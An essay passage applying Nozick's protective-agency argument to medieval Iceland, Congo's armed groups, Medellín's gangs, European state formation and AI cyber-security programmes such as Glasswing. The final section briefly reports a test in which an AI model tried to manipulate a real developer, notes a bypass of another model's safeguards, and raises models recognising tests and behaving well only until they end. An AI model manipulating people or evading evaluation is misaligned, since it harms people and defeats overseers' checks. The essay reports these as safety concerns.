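A company that buys the best available AI model to write its software agrees to a price and terms of service. It doesn't agree that the developer should become dominant, even if its payments help train the next model. Someone who has never used the model hasn't agreed to anything.

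The customers couldn't consent on that person's behalf either. Nozick's agency has only the rights that its clients transferred to it, and someone who buys software has no right to govern strangers. Most AI customers don't even give the developer the right to defend them, which the agency's clients do give it. So if a developer became strong enough to enforce its decisions on everyone, its sales would give it no more right to do so than any private person has.

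People could also lose power without any one developer gaining it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people might lose control of the economy, culture and the state even if no AI system or company tried to seize it. It argues that all three serve people fairly well largely because they depend on people. In the United States, about 60 percent of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending is around 70 percent of output. If AI did most of the work, people would earn and spend a much smaller share, and so would have less influence over what the economy produced. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would also have less reason to listen to its citizens.

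Both of Nozick's processes appear in this account. When competitors hand decisions to AI, companies adjust by doing the same, and those that insist on close human oversight eventually go out of business. Kulveit and colleagues add that the companies could use their growing wealth to influence the laws and attitudes that might otherwise have slowed them down. People might remain comfortable while losing their say, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, or they might eventually struggle to afford land, energy and food.

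This argument about the future assumes that AI can replace people in nearly all mental work, and that governments don't redistribute enough income or power to make up for it. Many of the steps, such as replacing a clerk with software, would violate nobody's rights by Nozick's standards, so anyone who judged the outcome only by those steps would have little to object to, even if nearly everyone hated the result. People would also have no single decision to resist, whereas the independents can resist the agency's ban. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want researchers to find ways to estimate how much influence people have already lost.

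## Did historical markets for private protection consolidate?

Bader's defence of Nozick depends on what competing protectors would have done, which we can't learn from imagined agencies. Real protectors competed without a strong state above them in medieval Iceland, early modern Europe and, more recently, eastern Congo. In Medellín, Colombia, hundreds of gangs sell protection alongside a working state. The number of protectors fell from many to a few in Iceland and Europe, but not in Congo or Medellín.

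Even in Iceland and Europe, the outcome supports Nozick's account only if clients chose to leave weak agencies for strong ones, roughly as he describes. A protector can also grow by buying out, allying with or conquering a rival, and a foreign state can decide the contest. Modern guard companies don't test any of this, because they work under states that stop them from fighting one another.

### Iceland's chiefs and their followers

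Norse settlers began arriving in Iceland in about 870, some fleeing a king who was uniting Norway by force. From about 930 they held a yearly general assembly, the Althing, which made laws and heard cases. They had no king, and their only public official, the Lawspeaker, had no power to enforce anything. Anyone who won a case had to carry out the judgment himself or find someone to help him.

A farmer in medieval Iceland usually turned to his chieftain for protection. A chieftaincy was private property that carried the right to vote in the law-making council and to appoint judges, and its owner could sell it, give it away or leave it to an heir. *Anarchist Visions of the Medieval Icelandic Non-State Socio-Political Order* (Gogłoza, 2018) describes how a farmer and a chieftain allied themselves by solemn public declarations. Either could end the relationship in a similar way, at a set time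 and before witnesses. A chieftain who failed to keep his followers lost prestige and sometimes had to sell his chieftaincy.

The chief's strength mattered because force decided most disputes. In *Chiefly Consumption in Commonwealth Iceland*, the anthropologist Durrenberger concludes from the recorded cases that the outcome usually depended on how many men backed each side, and seldom on guilt or correct procedure. Very few cases that reached the Althing ended in a legal decision; more ended in violence or arbitration.

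Icelanders also had ways to judge who was strong. Chiefs gave feasts that lasted for days and wore fine imported clothes and weapons, which showed that they could afford to support their friends. In one saga, the young Snorri came home from Norway with a shabby saddle and plain weapons. His stepfather assumed he was poor and set a low price at which either of them could buy the other's share of their farm, but Snorri paid the whole sum at once.

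So Iceland had two of the conditions that Nozick's spiral needs: strength decided disputes, and farmers could change protectors. The usual count is 39 chieftaincies after a reform in about 965. Suppose the chiefs had equal followings until one of them doubled his. If each side's chance of winning were proportional to its numbers, he would win two thirds of his followers' disputes with other chiefs' men, while a farmer who stayed with another chief would win about half of his. Farmers would then have had good reason to join the leader, and his advantage would have grown. Yet a few families took more than two centuries to gain control of the island.

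### Why the chiefs lasted so long

Alliances probably explain part of the delay. Chiefs made friends of one another with gifts, visits and feasts, so a farmer with a minor chief might still have several powerful men on his side at the Althing. The outcome of a dispute depended on the size of the coalition that turned up, and a farmer could have a strong one behind him without leaving his own chief.

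The law also limited switching between chiefs. The reform of about 965 divided Iceland into four quarters, and a chief needed the law-making council's permission to take on a farmer from another quarter. Even if every farmer had joined the strongest chief in his own quarter, four chiefs would have remained.

Durrenberger adds an economic reason. Early landowners relied on slaves, who produced little more than they consumed, so landowners had no reason to own more land than their households could use. By about 1000, some people had too little land to live on and began to work for wages. A landowner didn't have to feed these workers all year, so he could profit from a much larger estate. But no state guaranteed his title, so he could keep only the land he could defend.

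The political scientist Hall (2018), in *Not becoming a state*, puts more weight on feuds and the courts that settled them. He suggests, as a hypothesis to test, that together they kept breaking up concentrations of power without letting the country slide into chaos, and so removed the need for a state. Nozick, by contrast, thought feuds drive people towards a common protector.

### How 39 chieftaincies came under five families

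As landowners expanded, their claims collided and they used force more often. Every chief then needed more men than his rivals. On an island with limited land, he could get them only at other chiefs' expense. Durrenberger argues that this made a balance of power impossible. A chief who didn't expand lost his influence and followers, and soon stopped being a chief.

Ordinary farmers fed the chiefs' growing armies and risked their lives on raids, which also kept them from tending their hay and sheep. A farmer who refused might lose his land and livestock to his own chief or another, and even one who cooperated could lose everything when alliances shifted. Farmers may have kept their legal right to change chiefs, but it had become much less useful.

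By the middle of the thirteenth century, five families controlled all of Iceland. According to Hall, the early chiefs had retinues of 10 to 20 men, while these families could each field 700 to 800. Together they could field 3,500 to 4,000 fighters, in a country that had only 4,560 farmers with full rights at the start of the twelfth century. The fall from 39 chieftaincies to five families somewhat overstates the change, because a family could include several chiefs. Historians also disagree about whether power in practice ever matched the system described in the law books.

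It is hard to tell how much of this concentration was peaceful. Chieftaincies were for sale, so a rich family could acquire several without fighting, and families also gained wealth through marriage. But Durrenberger mainly describes raids, coerced support and seized land in the last decades. By then, farmers' free choice of chief seems to have contributed little to the concentration.

The five families never consolidated into one. From 1220 they fought among themselves, sometimes in two great alliances. Meanwhile, the price of Icelandic wool had fallen, and Norwegian merchants stopped coming just when the chiefs most wanted imported grain, timber and weapons to keep their supporters. In 1262 one chief, Gizur Thorvaldsson, got the others to accept the rule of the king of Norway, and by 1264 the submission was complete. The Icelanders asked for trading ships in return. They did end up with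 one dominant power, but it was a foreign state that already existed.

### Two readings of the same history

Friedman drew attention to Iceland in a 1979 essay, *Private Creation and Enforcement of Law*, later shortened for *The Machinery of Freedom*. He used Iceland to show that private people could make and enforce law, and tried to explain why its system stayed stable for so long. Libertarian writers have since gone further, and one whom Gogłoza quotes claims that in a stateless society "the only person who is “King” is the consumer."

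Gogłoza objects that this picture leaves out most Icelanders. Only a farmer who owned land, or who rented it and had his own dairy herd, could choose a chief. There were 4,560 farmers with full rights in a population of about 60,000, most of whom belonged to someone else's household. Adults without land had to attach themselves to a farmer and automatically counted as followers of his chief, so a labourer could change chiefs only by changing his home and his job. He could make new arrangements during four days each May.

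This is a strong objection to calling the system voluntary. It matters less for consolidation, because a market in which 4,560 heads of household choose among 39 sellers could still be competitive. A bigger difference from Friedman's proposal is that the law fixed the number of chieftaincies. A newcomer had to acquire an existing one, whereas Friedman relies on new agencies to keep the old ones in check.

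The other reading is that the market consolidated and then collapsed. Chiefs competed in Iceland for more than two centuries, which is good evidence that nothing forces protectors to merge quickly, even where strength decides disputes. But the freedom to change chiefs didn't stop a few families from taking over once large estates became profitable. Iceland's history therefore gives some support both to Friedman's view that such a system can last and to Nozick's view that it tends toward one dominant power.

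### Armed groups in eastern Congo

The evidence on Iceland comes mostly from sagas and law books. Eastern Congo allows a more systematic test of when an armed group takes sole control of a place. The central government lost control of much of the region in the 1990s, and militias, foreign-backed rebels and units of the Congolese army have since taxed and protected people for their own profit. Economists call such a group a "stationary bandit" if it settles in one place, keeps rivals out and takes regular taxes instead of raiding and moving on.

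*On the Origins of the State* (Sánchez de la Sierra, 2018) reconstructs the yearly history of 239 villages and 411 mining sites from 1995 to 2013. Surveyors spent a week in each village. They trained local experts to assemble its history, privately interviewed six to eight randomly chosen households, and then compared the accounts at a day-long meeting. People can misremember dates after ten or fifteen years, but comparing accounts gave the surveyors a chance to catch mistakes and biased stories.

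He then used two sudden price changes. In 2000, speculation before the release of Sony's PlayStation 2 pushed the price of coltan, a mineral used in electronics, from $90 to $590 a kilogram. The price then collapsed. Gold rose sharply after 2006 and by 2012 cost up to six times as much as before. A coltan miner produces about 20 kilograms a day, which carriers can't easily hide, while a gold miner produces at most about ten grams. An armed group can therefore tax coltan as it leaves the mine but has to find another way to profit from gold.

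The main comparison takes this form, where each outcome is something like whether an armed group controlled place *j* in year *t*:

outcome = (effect of place *j*) + (effect of year *t*) + *a* × coltan × log(coltan price) + *b* × gold × log(gold price) + error

"Coltan" and "gold" equal 1 if the place has that mineral and 0 if it doesn't. The place effects remove lasting differences between villages, and the year effects remove the influence of events that affected the whole region, such as the start of a war. The regression then measures whether armed groups behaved differently in coltan areas when coltan became expensive, and likewise for gold. Sánchez de la Sierra used American prices because the armed groups' actions could have changed local ones.

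When the price of coltan rose, armed groups took control of coltan mines, set up customs posts and protected the miners. Doubling the price raised an index of these activities at the mines by 0.16 standard deviations. The effect was concentrated near airstrips, since traders ship coltan by plane. When the price of gold rose, armed groups settled in the villages where miners' families lived and spent their money. Doubling the gold price raised a similar index there by 0.33 standard deviations. The groups also sold work permits to gold miners and set up systems to tax the villagers.

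Some of these groups developed elaborate administrations. By September 2017, a militia called the NDC-R had 2,377 fighters and administrators and collected a monthly poll tax from 38,480 adults in 108 villages. It also took a census, punished theft and had its own anthem.

Violence often came first. In 2000, the share of coltan areas that suffered an attack rose by 65 percentage points, compared with 25 in gold areas. Of the 615 episodes in the data in which one group controlled a village, 37 percent involved foreign-backed groups, 26 percent army units, 19 percent regional militias and only 18 percent militias that villagers had formed themselves. These village militias most resemble Nozick's mutual-protection groups, and households considered them legitimate in 75 percent of their episodes, compared with 17 percent for foreign-backed groups. But a foreign-backed rebel army had created even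 some of these village militias.

People gained from some of their rulers. Sánchez de la Sierra measured welfare with an index of households' cattle purchases, weddings and migration into the village. A militia's control raised the index by 0.24 standard deviations and an army unit's by 0.32, while a foreign-backed group's control brought no gain. Armed groups may have chosen villages that were about to prosper, so he also compared places before and after a 2003 peace agreement that made some groups leave, and he reached the same conclusion. In Konrad and Skaperdas's model, by contrast, rulers leave peasants no better off.

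Villages under a militia attracted more newcomers, which is the closest the study comes to showing customers changing protectors. But there is no sign that this migration helped any group dominate the region. The war that began in 1998 involved about 30 local militias and nine foreign armies, and 132 armed groups were active in 2017. The two counts come from different sources and may define a group differently, but they don't suggest that the groups were consolidating into one. An armed group could quickly gain sole control of a mine or a village while the region remained divided.

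Outside states affected the result throughout. Foreign governments backed some of the groups, and the peace agreement brought several rebel forces into the Congolese army, where many kept their old commanders. *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence*, a later study by Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues, found that when a military operation ended rebels' local monopolies and made it impossible for them to tax residents, the rebels began to plunder residents instead.

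### Medellín's gangs

Medellín has a professional bureaucracy, plenty of tax revenue and about as many police officers per person as Los Angeles. Yet *Gang rule* (Blattman, Duncan and colleagues, 2024) counts more than 350 neighbourhood gangs there, known as *combos*. A typical combo has 15 to 40 paid members and a territory of a few blocks, with borders that most residents know. It earns most of its money from drugs, but it may also stop fights, recover debts and punish thieves.

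About 17 to 19 larger criminal groups, called *razones*, stand above the combos. They supply drugs wholesale, lend military support and settle conflicts between gangs. Each razón has on average about 20 combos beneath it, but most combos choose their own leaders and keep their profits. In *Understanding criminal organizations*, a set of research slides, Blattman, Duncan and colleagues (2022) report only two main cases in which a razón took over its combos. One razón, Los Triana, appoints neighbourhood leaders from outside, moves them around and pays them a salary with bonuses.

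This is surprising, because a merger would prevent wars between the gangs and let them charge monopoly prices. Blattman and colleagues suggest three obstacles. A large organisation with many members and records is easier for the police to break up. Its bosses would struggle to supervise work that depends on knowing each neighbourhood well, and few criminals have experience of running anything so complicated.

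The police are one reason Medellín's gangs stay small. Without a strong state, gangs might have less reason to avoid merging. So the survival of 350 gangs in Medellín doesn't show that 350 protectors would survive in Nozick's state of nature.

The city is more useful as evidence on Cowen's collusion dilemma. The razones host negotiations between gangs, enforce the borders between them and discipline leaders who start fights. The arrangement seems to work reasonably well, since Blattman, Lessing and Tobón report a homicide rate far below Chicago's. But the razones also coordinate drug prices. In one neighbourhood, a plentiful new supply of marijuana led one seller to cut his price from about $1 a packet to 66 cents. The other sellers complained to their razón, which called a meeting, and everyone agreed to charge 66 cents.

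This is close to what Cowen predicts, because the body that keeps the peace also manages competition. But it is a mild example, since the meeting accepted the lower price and did not punish the seller who introduced it. The razones also control the drug supply and have their own soldiers, which gives them more power over their members than an ordinary arbitration court would have.

Medellín also shows how a weaker protector can survive beside a stronger one. Blattman and colleagues surveyed nearly 7,000 residents and businesses in 2019. In 31 percent of low- and middle-income neighbourhoods, residents said that the combo responded to disputes and disorder more often than the state did. The state could defeat any combo in battle, but people found the combo easier to reach and quicker to arrive. Households that paid a combo for protection typically gave about $1 a week, and businesses that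 paid gave about $2. Roughly half of respondents expected threats or violence against anyone who refused, so many of those who paid were not freely choosing their protector.

A stronger state didn't drive the gangs out either. In 1987 the city redrew its administrative borders, which left some blocks closer than their neighbours to a police station and other offices. Decades later, residents of blocks left 400 metres closer reported 23 percent more gang rule. The effect appeared mainly where drug profits were likely to be high. Gang leaders said they kept order partly so that the police would have no reason to come. Unlike Nozick's agencies, which depend on clients' fees, the gangs therefore had a reason to supply protection even if it earned them little.

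Sicily also has many protectors operating within a state, because the mafia that sells protection there has long consisted of separate families. As in Medellín, the difficulty is that nobody knows what those families would do without the Italian state.

### How European rulers removed their rivals

Consolidation went furthest in Europe. In a 1985 account that Sánchez de la Sierra uses as a starting point, the sociologist Charles Tilly compared the making of European states to organised crime. He defined a racketeer as someone who creates a threat and then charges people to reduce it. By that standard, many rulers ran protection rackets, because their subjects paid for defence against dangers that the rulers had exaggerated or caused.

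In Tilly's account, a lord fought to hold off his rivals or defeat them. War cost money, so he taxed the people he controlled, and he needed officials, records and courts to collect the taxes. These also helped him subdue other powerful men in his own territory, which brought in more money for the next war. Over the following centuries, stronger neighbours crushed or absorbed most of those who were trying to build states in 1500.

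The rulers who survived still had to disarm the great lords at home. In England, the Tudor monarchs broke up the lords' private armies, demolished their fortresses and discouraged tenants from fighting for their lords. The French crown began to destroy rebel nobles' castles in the 1620s, but needed about another half-century to establish an effective monopoly of force. Even then, European rulers relied on local landowners to govern for them, because no king could afford enough officials to reach every village.

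Nobody in this history was competing for customers in Friedman's sense, because peasants could not switch to a king who charged lower taxes. Ordinary people influenced their rulers mainly by resisting them, and Tilly thought this resistance won them legal rights, courts of appeal and representative assemblies. Nozick's clients are supposed to get these protections by threatening to leave.

The disappearance of hundreds of small European powers is hard to explain without giving conquest a large role, although trade or marriage mattered more than war in some places. Tilly admitted that his essay offered few illustrations and hardly any evidence.

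### Was an invisible hand at work?

The routes were quite different in the four cases:

| | Protectors at the start | Protectors at the end | Time | Main route | Part played by outside states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iceland | About 39 chieftaincies, around 965 | Five families by the mid-1200s, then the king of Norway | Nearly 300 years | Purchase, marriage and alliance, then force | Norway controlled trade, pressed for submission and took over |
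| Eastern Congo | About 30 local militias and nine foreign armies, from 1998 | 132 armed groups in 2017 | About 20 years | Attack and settlement, one village or mine at a time | Foreign backing, a peace agreement and Congolese army units |
| Medellín | Gangs in most neighbourhoods by the 1980s, number unknown | More than 350 gangs under 17 to 19 larger groups | About 40 years | Alliance, with few takeovers | The Colombian state is stronger than any gang |
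| Europe | Very many would-be states in 1500 | Far fewer by the 1800s | About 300 years | Conquest and the disarming of local lords | Rival states fought and absorbed one another |

None of these cases offers good evidence that customers' own choices produced a dominant protector. Iceland comes closest, because a chief who neglected his followers could lose them and then have to sell his chieftaincy. But by the time only a handful of powerful chiefs remained, farmers were supporting them largely out of fear.

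This doesn't rule out an invisible hand, since the result may still have been unplanned. Tilly held that European rulers wanted to defeat their rivals and enjoy their power, and that they created national states without intending to and usually without foreseeing them. The Icelandic chiefs who fought one another to exhaustion probably didn't intend to bring the island under Norwegian rule either.

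So a monopoly can be unplanned and still rest on robbery and killing. Nozick's argument also requires that each client join willingly and that the dominant agency attack only wrongdoers. These histories support his general suspicion that protectors tend to absorb one another, at least when land or tax revenue rewards the larger ones, but they give almost no support to the mechanism he uses to explain how this could happen without violating anyone's rights.

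Rothbard's view that states begin in conquest fits Europe well, and it also fits much of Congo. It fits Iceland less well, because the chiefs agreed to accept the king after years of fighting one another. Rothbard and Friedman hoped that competition between protectors would last, and in early Iceland it held up better than Nozick might have expected. But their argument also needs competition to keep protectors honest, and in Congo and Medellín many protectors survive without most people having a safe way to choose between them.

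### What so few cases can prove

Iceland alone refutes both the claim that competing protectors must merge within a generation and the claim that a right to change protectors always preserves competition. But the four cases can't show how likely either outcome is. Europe's many countries don't count as separate trials, because their rulers fought, married and imitated one another.

The cases are also a poor sample. Victorious rulers had clerks and historians, while many of their rivals and most early stateless societies left few records or none. Sánchez de la Sierra quotes Tilly's warning about European state-building: "Only the positive cases are well-documented." This gap in the records makes consolidation look more common than it was. Writers who favour private law have the opposite bias, because they look for stateless societies that lasted. Iceland attracts them partly because it lasted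 long enough to write its laws down.

Nozick's prediction is also hard to test because he expects one dominant agency in each area but doesn't say how large an area is. Much of eastern Congo fits the prediction if an area is a village, but not if it is the whole region. In Iceland in 1250, five families each dominated their own district, but none dominated the island.

A better test would follow many places from the time they lost their government, whatever happened to them afterwards. It would record how many protectors each place had, why people switched between them, and whether a protector who gained clients then won more disputes. Sánchez de la Sierra's village histories are a step towards this, but they mostly record who controlled each village, with much less on who else was competing for it. In most of his villages, people who disliked the group in charge would have had to leave home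 to escape it, so even a complete record could not show how customers behave when they are free to switch protectors.

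## Do technology firms already act as protective agencies?

Unlike most villagers in eastern Congo, companies that buy digital security can usually change suppliers. Those suppliers now include AI developers such as Anthropic, whose Glasswing programme gives selected organisations a Claude model that it doesn't release to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), AI models can now find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. If this kind of security works as Nozick thinks protection does, clients should move to whichever firm has the strongest model.

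### Defence without courts or force

Most technology firms do only one of a protective agency's jobs, defending clients. Some online marketplaces also rule on disputes between buyers and sellers, but the loser can go to a state court. The heaviest penalty a firm can normally impose is to close an account. If a bank's security company traces stolen money to a gang, the bank still needs the police to arrest anyone, and American law generally forbids the company to break into the gang's computers. A firm also can't forbid a rival to build an AI model, though it can refuse to let the rival use the firm's model.

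AI developers put similar limits on their most powerful security tools. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data and attacks that knock services offline, even for approved users. OpenAI lets users test only systems they own or have permission to test. A user who turned these tools to revenge would risk losing access to them. Nozick's agency also discourages private revenge, but it punishes offenders itself, while these firms leave punishment to the state.

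### Who gets the strongest models

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Glasswing and a model called Claude Mythos Preview, which it did not plan to make generally available. It reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine that ran it. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could fix such flaws before attackers found them.

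Anthropic decided who could join Project Glasswing, and in June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. 9to5Mac (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that NATO and Samsung were among the newcomers. Anthropic covered the first $100 million of usage, then charged $25 for every million tokens (short pieces of text) the model read and $125 for every million it wrote. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives starting prices of $8 and $40 for a later version. A monopolist with captive customers would have had little reason to cut its price by two thirds, although Anthropic's costs may also have fallen.

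In October, Anthropic began moving Glasswing's members into a wider programme with three levels of access. Any security team can apply. OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak.

| Level of access | Main use | Who can apply | Further limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit on an organisation's users |
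| Anthropic, Red Team | Authorised practice attacks | Organisations | 75 users |
| Anthropic, Specialized | Practice attacks on systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 users; the US government helps to review each application |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Reviewing code, responding to attacks, testing patches | Organisations and individuals | Newest models keep their standard restrictions |
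| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Authorised practice attacks and research into flaws | Organisations | The strongest cyber model needs a separate approval |

UC Today's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak With GPT-5.6-Cyber as Autonomous Threats Grow* reports that in OpenAI's own tests of advanced tasks, such as combining several flaws into one attack, the specialised model for Red users completed 95 percent of requests, compared with 2 percent at the Blue level. OpenAI warns that no purchase guarantees access, so money alone won't buy the strongest protection, though it presumably would from Nozick's agencies.

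OpenAI has also promised $1 billion of subsidised access over six months to local governments, infrastructure operators, community banks and nonprofits. The offer resembles the cheap protection that Nozick's agency owes poorer independents as compensation, except that OpenAI's subsidy is voluntary.

A large client can leave one of these firms fairly easily. Cisco and CrowdStrike take part in Glasswing, and Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* lists both among Daybreak's partners, so they can compare the models and drop the worse one. Daybreak's partners can also build OpenAI's models into the services they sell, so a small business may get this protection from a security company that chooses the model for it. A client that a developer expels is in a weaker position. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion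 if it sees activity that violates its policies, so it judges its own dispute with the client.

### Microsoft and Starlink in Ukraine

Until the Russian invasion of February 2022, the Ukrainian government kept its data on servers in its own buildings, where missiles could reach them. A week before the invasion, parliament changed the law so that the data could be moved to data centres abroad. Microsoft helped move it, watched Ukrainian networks for Russian attacks, and promised free services until the end of 2023. In November 2022, Microsoft valued its support at more than $400 million. The Ukrainian government chose what to move, but how long the services stayed free was up to Microsoft. Switching to another cloud company during the war would have been difficult but possible, since Amazon and Google were also helping Ukraine.

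Ukraine's army used Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, to communicate at the front and to guide drones, and Ukraine had no comparable alternative. Musk said in 2023 that he had refused an urgent request to switch on coverage as far as Sevastopol, in Russian-occupied Crimea. He believed Ukraine meant to attack the Russian fleet there, and he didn't want SpaceX to be complicit. The US Defense Department announced a contract for Starlink service in Ukraine in June 2023, and Poland has paid for many of the terminals. When Poland's foreign minister suggested in March 2025 that his country might have to look for another supplier, Musk replied that there was no substitute.

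Ukraine's position with Starlink was much closer to that of a client stuck with a dominant agency than anything in Glasswing or Daybreak. In Nozick's spiral, an agency becomes dominant because people who keep losing disputes with its clients switch to it. SpaceX instead gained its position through an advantage in producing a service, having launched thousands of satellites before anyone else could. Starlink therefore shows how a state can come to depend on one firm without that spiral.

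### Is cyber defence worth less when others have more?

In Nozick's market, a client is worse off when his neighbour hires a stronger agency, because the two may quarrel. A hospital doesn't normally suffer when a bank buys better security software, though it might if criminals who gave up on the bank attacked the hospital instead. Gangs that extort money from whoever is easiest to hack could plausibly switch targets in this way, but a foreign government that wants to disable a particular power grid is much less likely to. Apart from that risk, the hospital mainly needs a defence that can cope with the attackers' AI models, whatever other organisations have bought.

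Whether a hospital needs the leading model depends partly on whether different models find the same flaws. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws. The attackers' model can find 60, while the hospital's finds 50, which the hospital fixes. If every model finds the easiest flaws first, those 50 are all among the attackers' 60, so the attackers can still use the other 10. With a model as good as the attackers', the hospital would find and fix all 60.

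If each model's finds are instead independent of the other's, the attackers are left with about half of their 60 flaws, or 30. Switching to a defending model that finds 60 would reduce this only to 24, while adding a second model that finds 50 would reduce it to 15. The hospital would then do better to hire two ordinary protectors than to hire only the best one. Real models probably fall somewhere in between. Since an attacker may need only one way in, organisations with a lot to lose will still want the strongest model they can get.

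The hospital also needs to match only the models that attackers can use. If developers keep their best models away from criminals, a defender with the second-best model may be safe from most attackers. Effective restrictions on access therefore weaken the pressure to buy from the leading developer.

Published software patches fit Nozick's model even less well. When Anthropic reported the OpenBSD flaw and the maintainers fixed it, everyone who installed the update was safe from it, including people who had never paid Anthropic. The fix also remains if a client changes suppliers, whereas a client who leaves one of Nozick's agencies loses that agency's protection. But a fix to a bank's private software helps only the bank and its customers. A public patch can also show attackers where the flaw was, which puts people who are slow to update in more danger for a while.

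A better model is also of limited use if nobody has time to act on what it finds. By June 2026, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic described checking, reporting and fixing them as the bottleneck. If a team can fix 20 flaws a month, a model that finds 100 a month will help only a little more than one that finds 60, mainly by giving the team more flaws to choose from. Relative strength probably matters more in catching an intruder who is already inside a network, because that is more like a direct contest.

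### How far apart are the leading models?

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests how well AI models carry out cyberattacks. One of its tests, "The Last Ones", simulates a corporate network that an attacker can take over in 32 steps, which the Institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, the Institute reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the test, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

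OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish the simulation "The Last Ones", in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. On separate expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4 percent of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6 percent, a difference within the margin of error, according to The Decoder. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, and gave GPT-5.5's result as 3 of 10. The newer version was also the first model to finish a second simulation, of an industrial control system.

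Six successes against three is weak evidence of a lead when each model made only ten attempts. If the two models were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this wide more than a third of the time. So these tests don't reliably show that a client who chose the second-best developer in the spring of 2026 gave up much. Later scores don't settle the matter either. Anthropic reports 76.3 percent for Mythos 5.2 on one cyber benchmark and 61 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, but notes that each company's score comes from a different set of tasks.

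AISI also notes that its simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The results show how well each model attacks an unguarded network, but Nozick's spiral depends on whether the best model's attacks would beat the second-best model's defence. Researchers could test this by letting each leading model attack a network that each of the others defends. If only the strongest model could hold off its own attacks, cyber defence would be a relative good in much the way Nozick supposed.

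### The antitrust objection to Glasswing

In April 2026, Madhavi Singh argued in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, that Glasswing might break Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American law against agreements that restrain trade. Google could use Mythos to secure its browser while competing browser makers had to wait. CrowdStrike was a member, but smaller security firms were not. Once similar models became public, the firms left out would be easier to attack, giving their customers a reason to switch to members. Singh also worried that partners who shared technical information for safety might start to coordinate in other ways, and that their "best practices" might become standards that kept newcomers out.

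This is close to Cowen's collusion dilemma, but Cowen's cartel needs its members to act together against outsiders. According to Anthropic's announcements, the company itself chooses who gets the model, and American law is usually more tolerant of one firm choosing its customers than of competitors jointly refusing to deal with someone. Singh's charge of a group boycott is therefore weak unless the partners had a say in who else could join. Her concern about shared information doesn't depend on who chose the partners, because several of them compete directly with one another.

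Anthropic said it restricted the model because anything that can find flaws can also exploit them, and because it knew of no developer with safeguards strong and precise enough to prevent this misuse. The developer Simon Willison found this convincing in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). Singh points out that OpenAI once called its GPT-2 model too dangerous to release, and that the large-scale harms it feared did not follow. Hindustan Times' *Project Glasswing aims to secure the world’s software, and Anthropic’s mythology* makes the same comparison and adds that scarcity supports a high price. The Institute's results make it hard to dismiss the danger as marketing, but a restriction can be both justified and profitable.

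The restrictions also loosened fairly quickly. South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026) reports that Anthropic released a version with safeguards, Claude Fable 5, in June. By October, even individual researchers could apply for the first level of cyber access. Partners who wanted a lasting advantage over their competitors would not have welcomed this, although a rival browser maker could still have lost several months.

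Singh proposes that the companies ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it would challenge their plans. The department could examine how long access would stay exclusive and whether partners used the model only for security. It issued such letters quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic, when medical suppliers wanted to cooperate. A letter wouldn't rule out a later prosecution, so the state would keep the final decision.

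### Could a state come to depend on one company's AI?

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that it had to switch both models off for every customer to be sure of complying. The government's letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards, but believed that other public models could find the same minor flaws without such a workaround.

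The government then decided who got the models back. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that the government first let around 100 American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Anthropic had less power here than Nozick's dominant agency, since it couldn't enforce even its own decision about whom to serve.

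The AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra, writing in Planned Obsolescence, worries that this could change. She expects governments to need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. At present, the leading companies are within months of one another. But if AI greatly accelerated AI research, a lead of a few months could become a huge difference in ability, and everyone else's systems might be useless against the leader's. People might then have to rely on the leader's system, Claude for example, to protect them from that same system. If the company had trained it to obey the chief executive, the police and army would depend on a system under that executive's control.

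The danger depends on a much larger lead than the Institute measured in 2026, and on a government that lets its alternatives disappear. But the June order is less reassuring than it looks, because a government that switches off the model guarding its own power grid makes the grid easier to attack. Such an order does more harm as the government's dependence grows. Infrastructure operators got Mythos 5 back first, which suggests that officials already took this risk seriously.

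Governments would also need a way to tell whether a protector's AI was dangerous. In July 2026, the Institute ran 122 trials with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions, as iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports. With its safety filters off, Mythos 5 tried to manipulate a real software developer outside the test. A public body discovered this with its own staff and equipment, so a state can check a supplier's AI without relying on the supplier's word. Such checks could become much harder if a future model recognised the test and behaved well until it ended.

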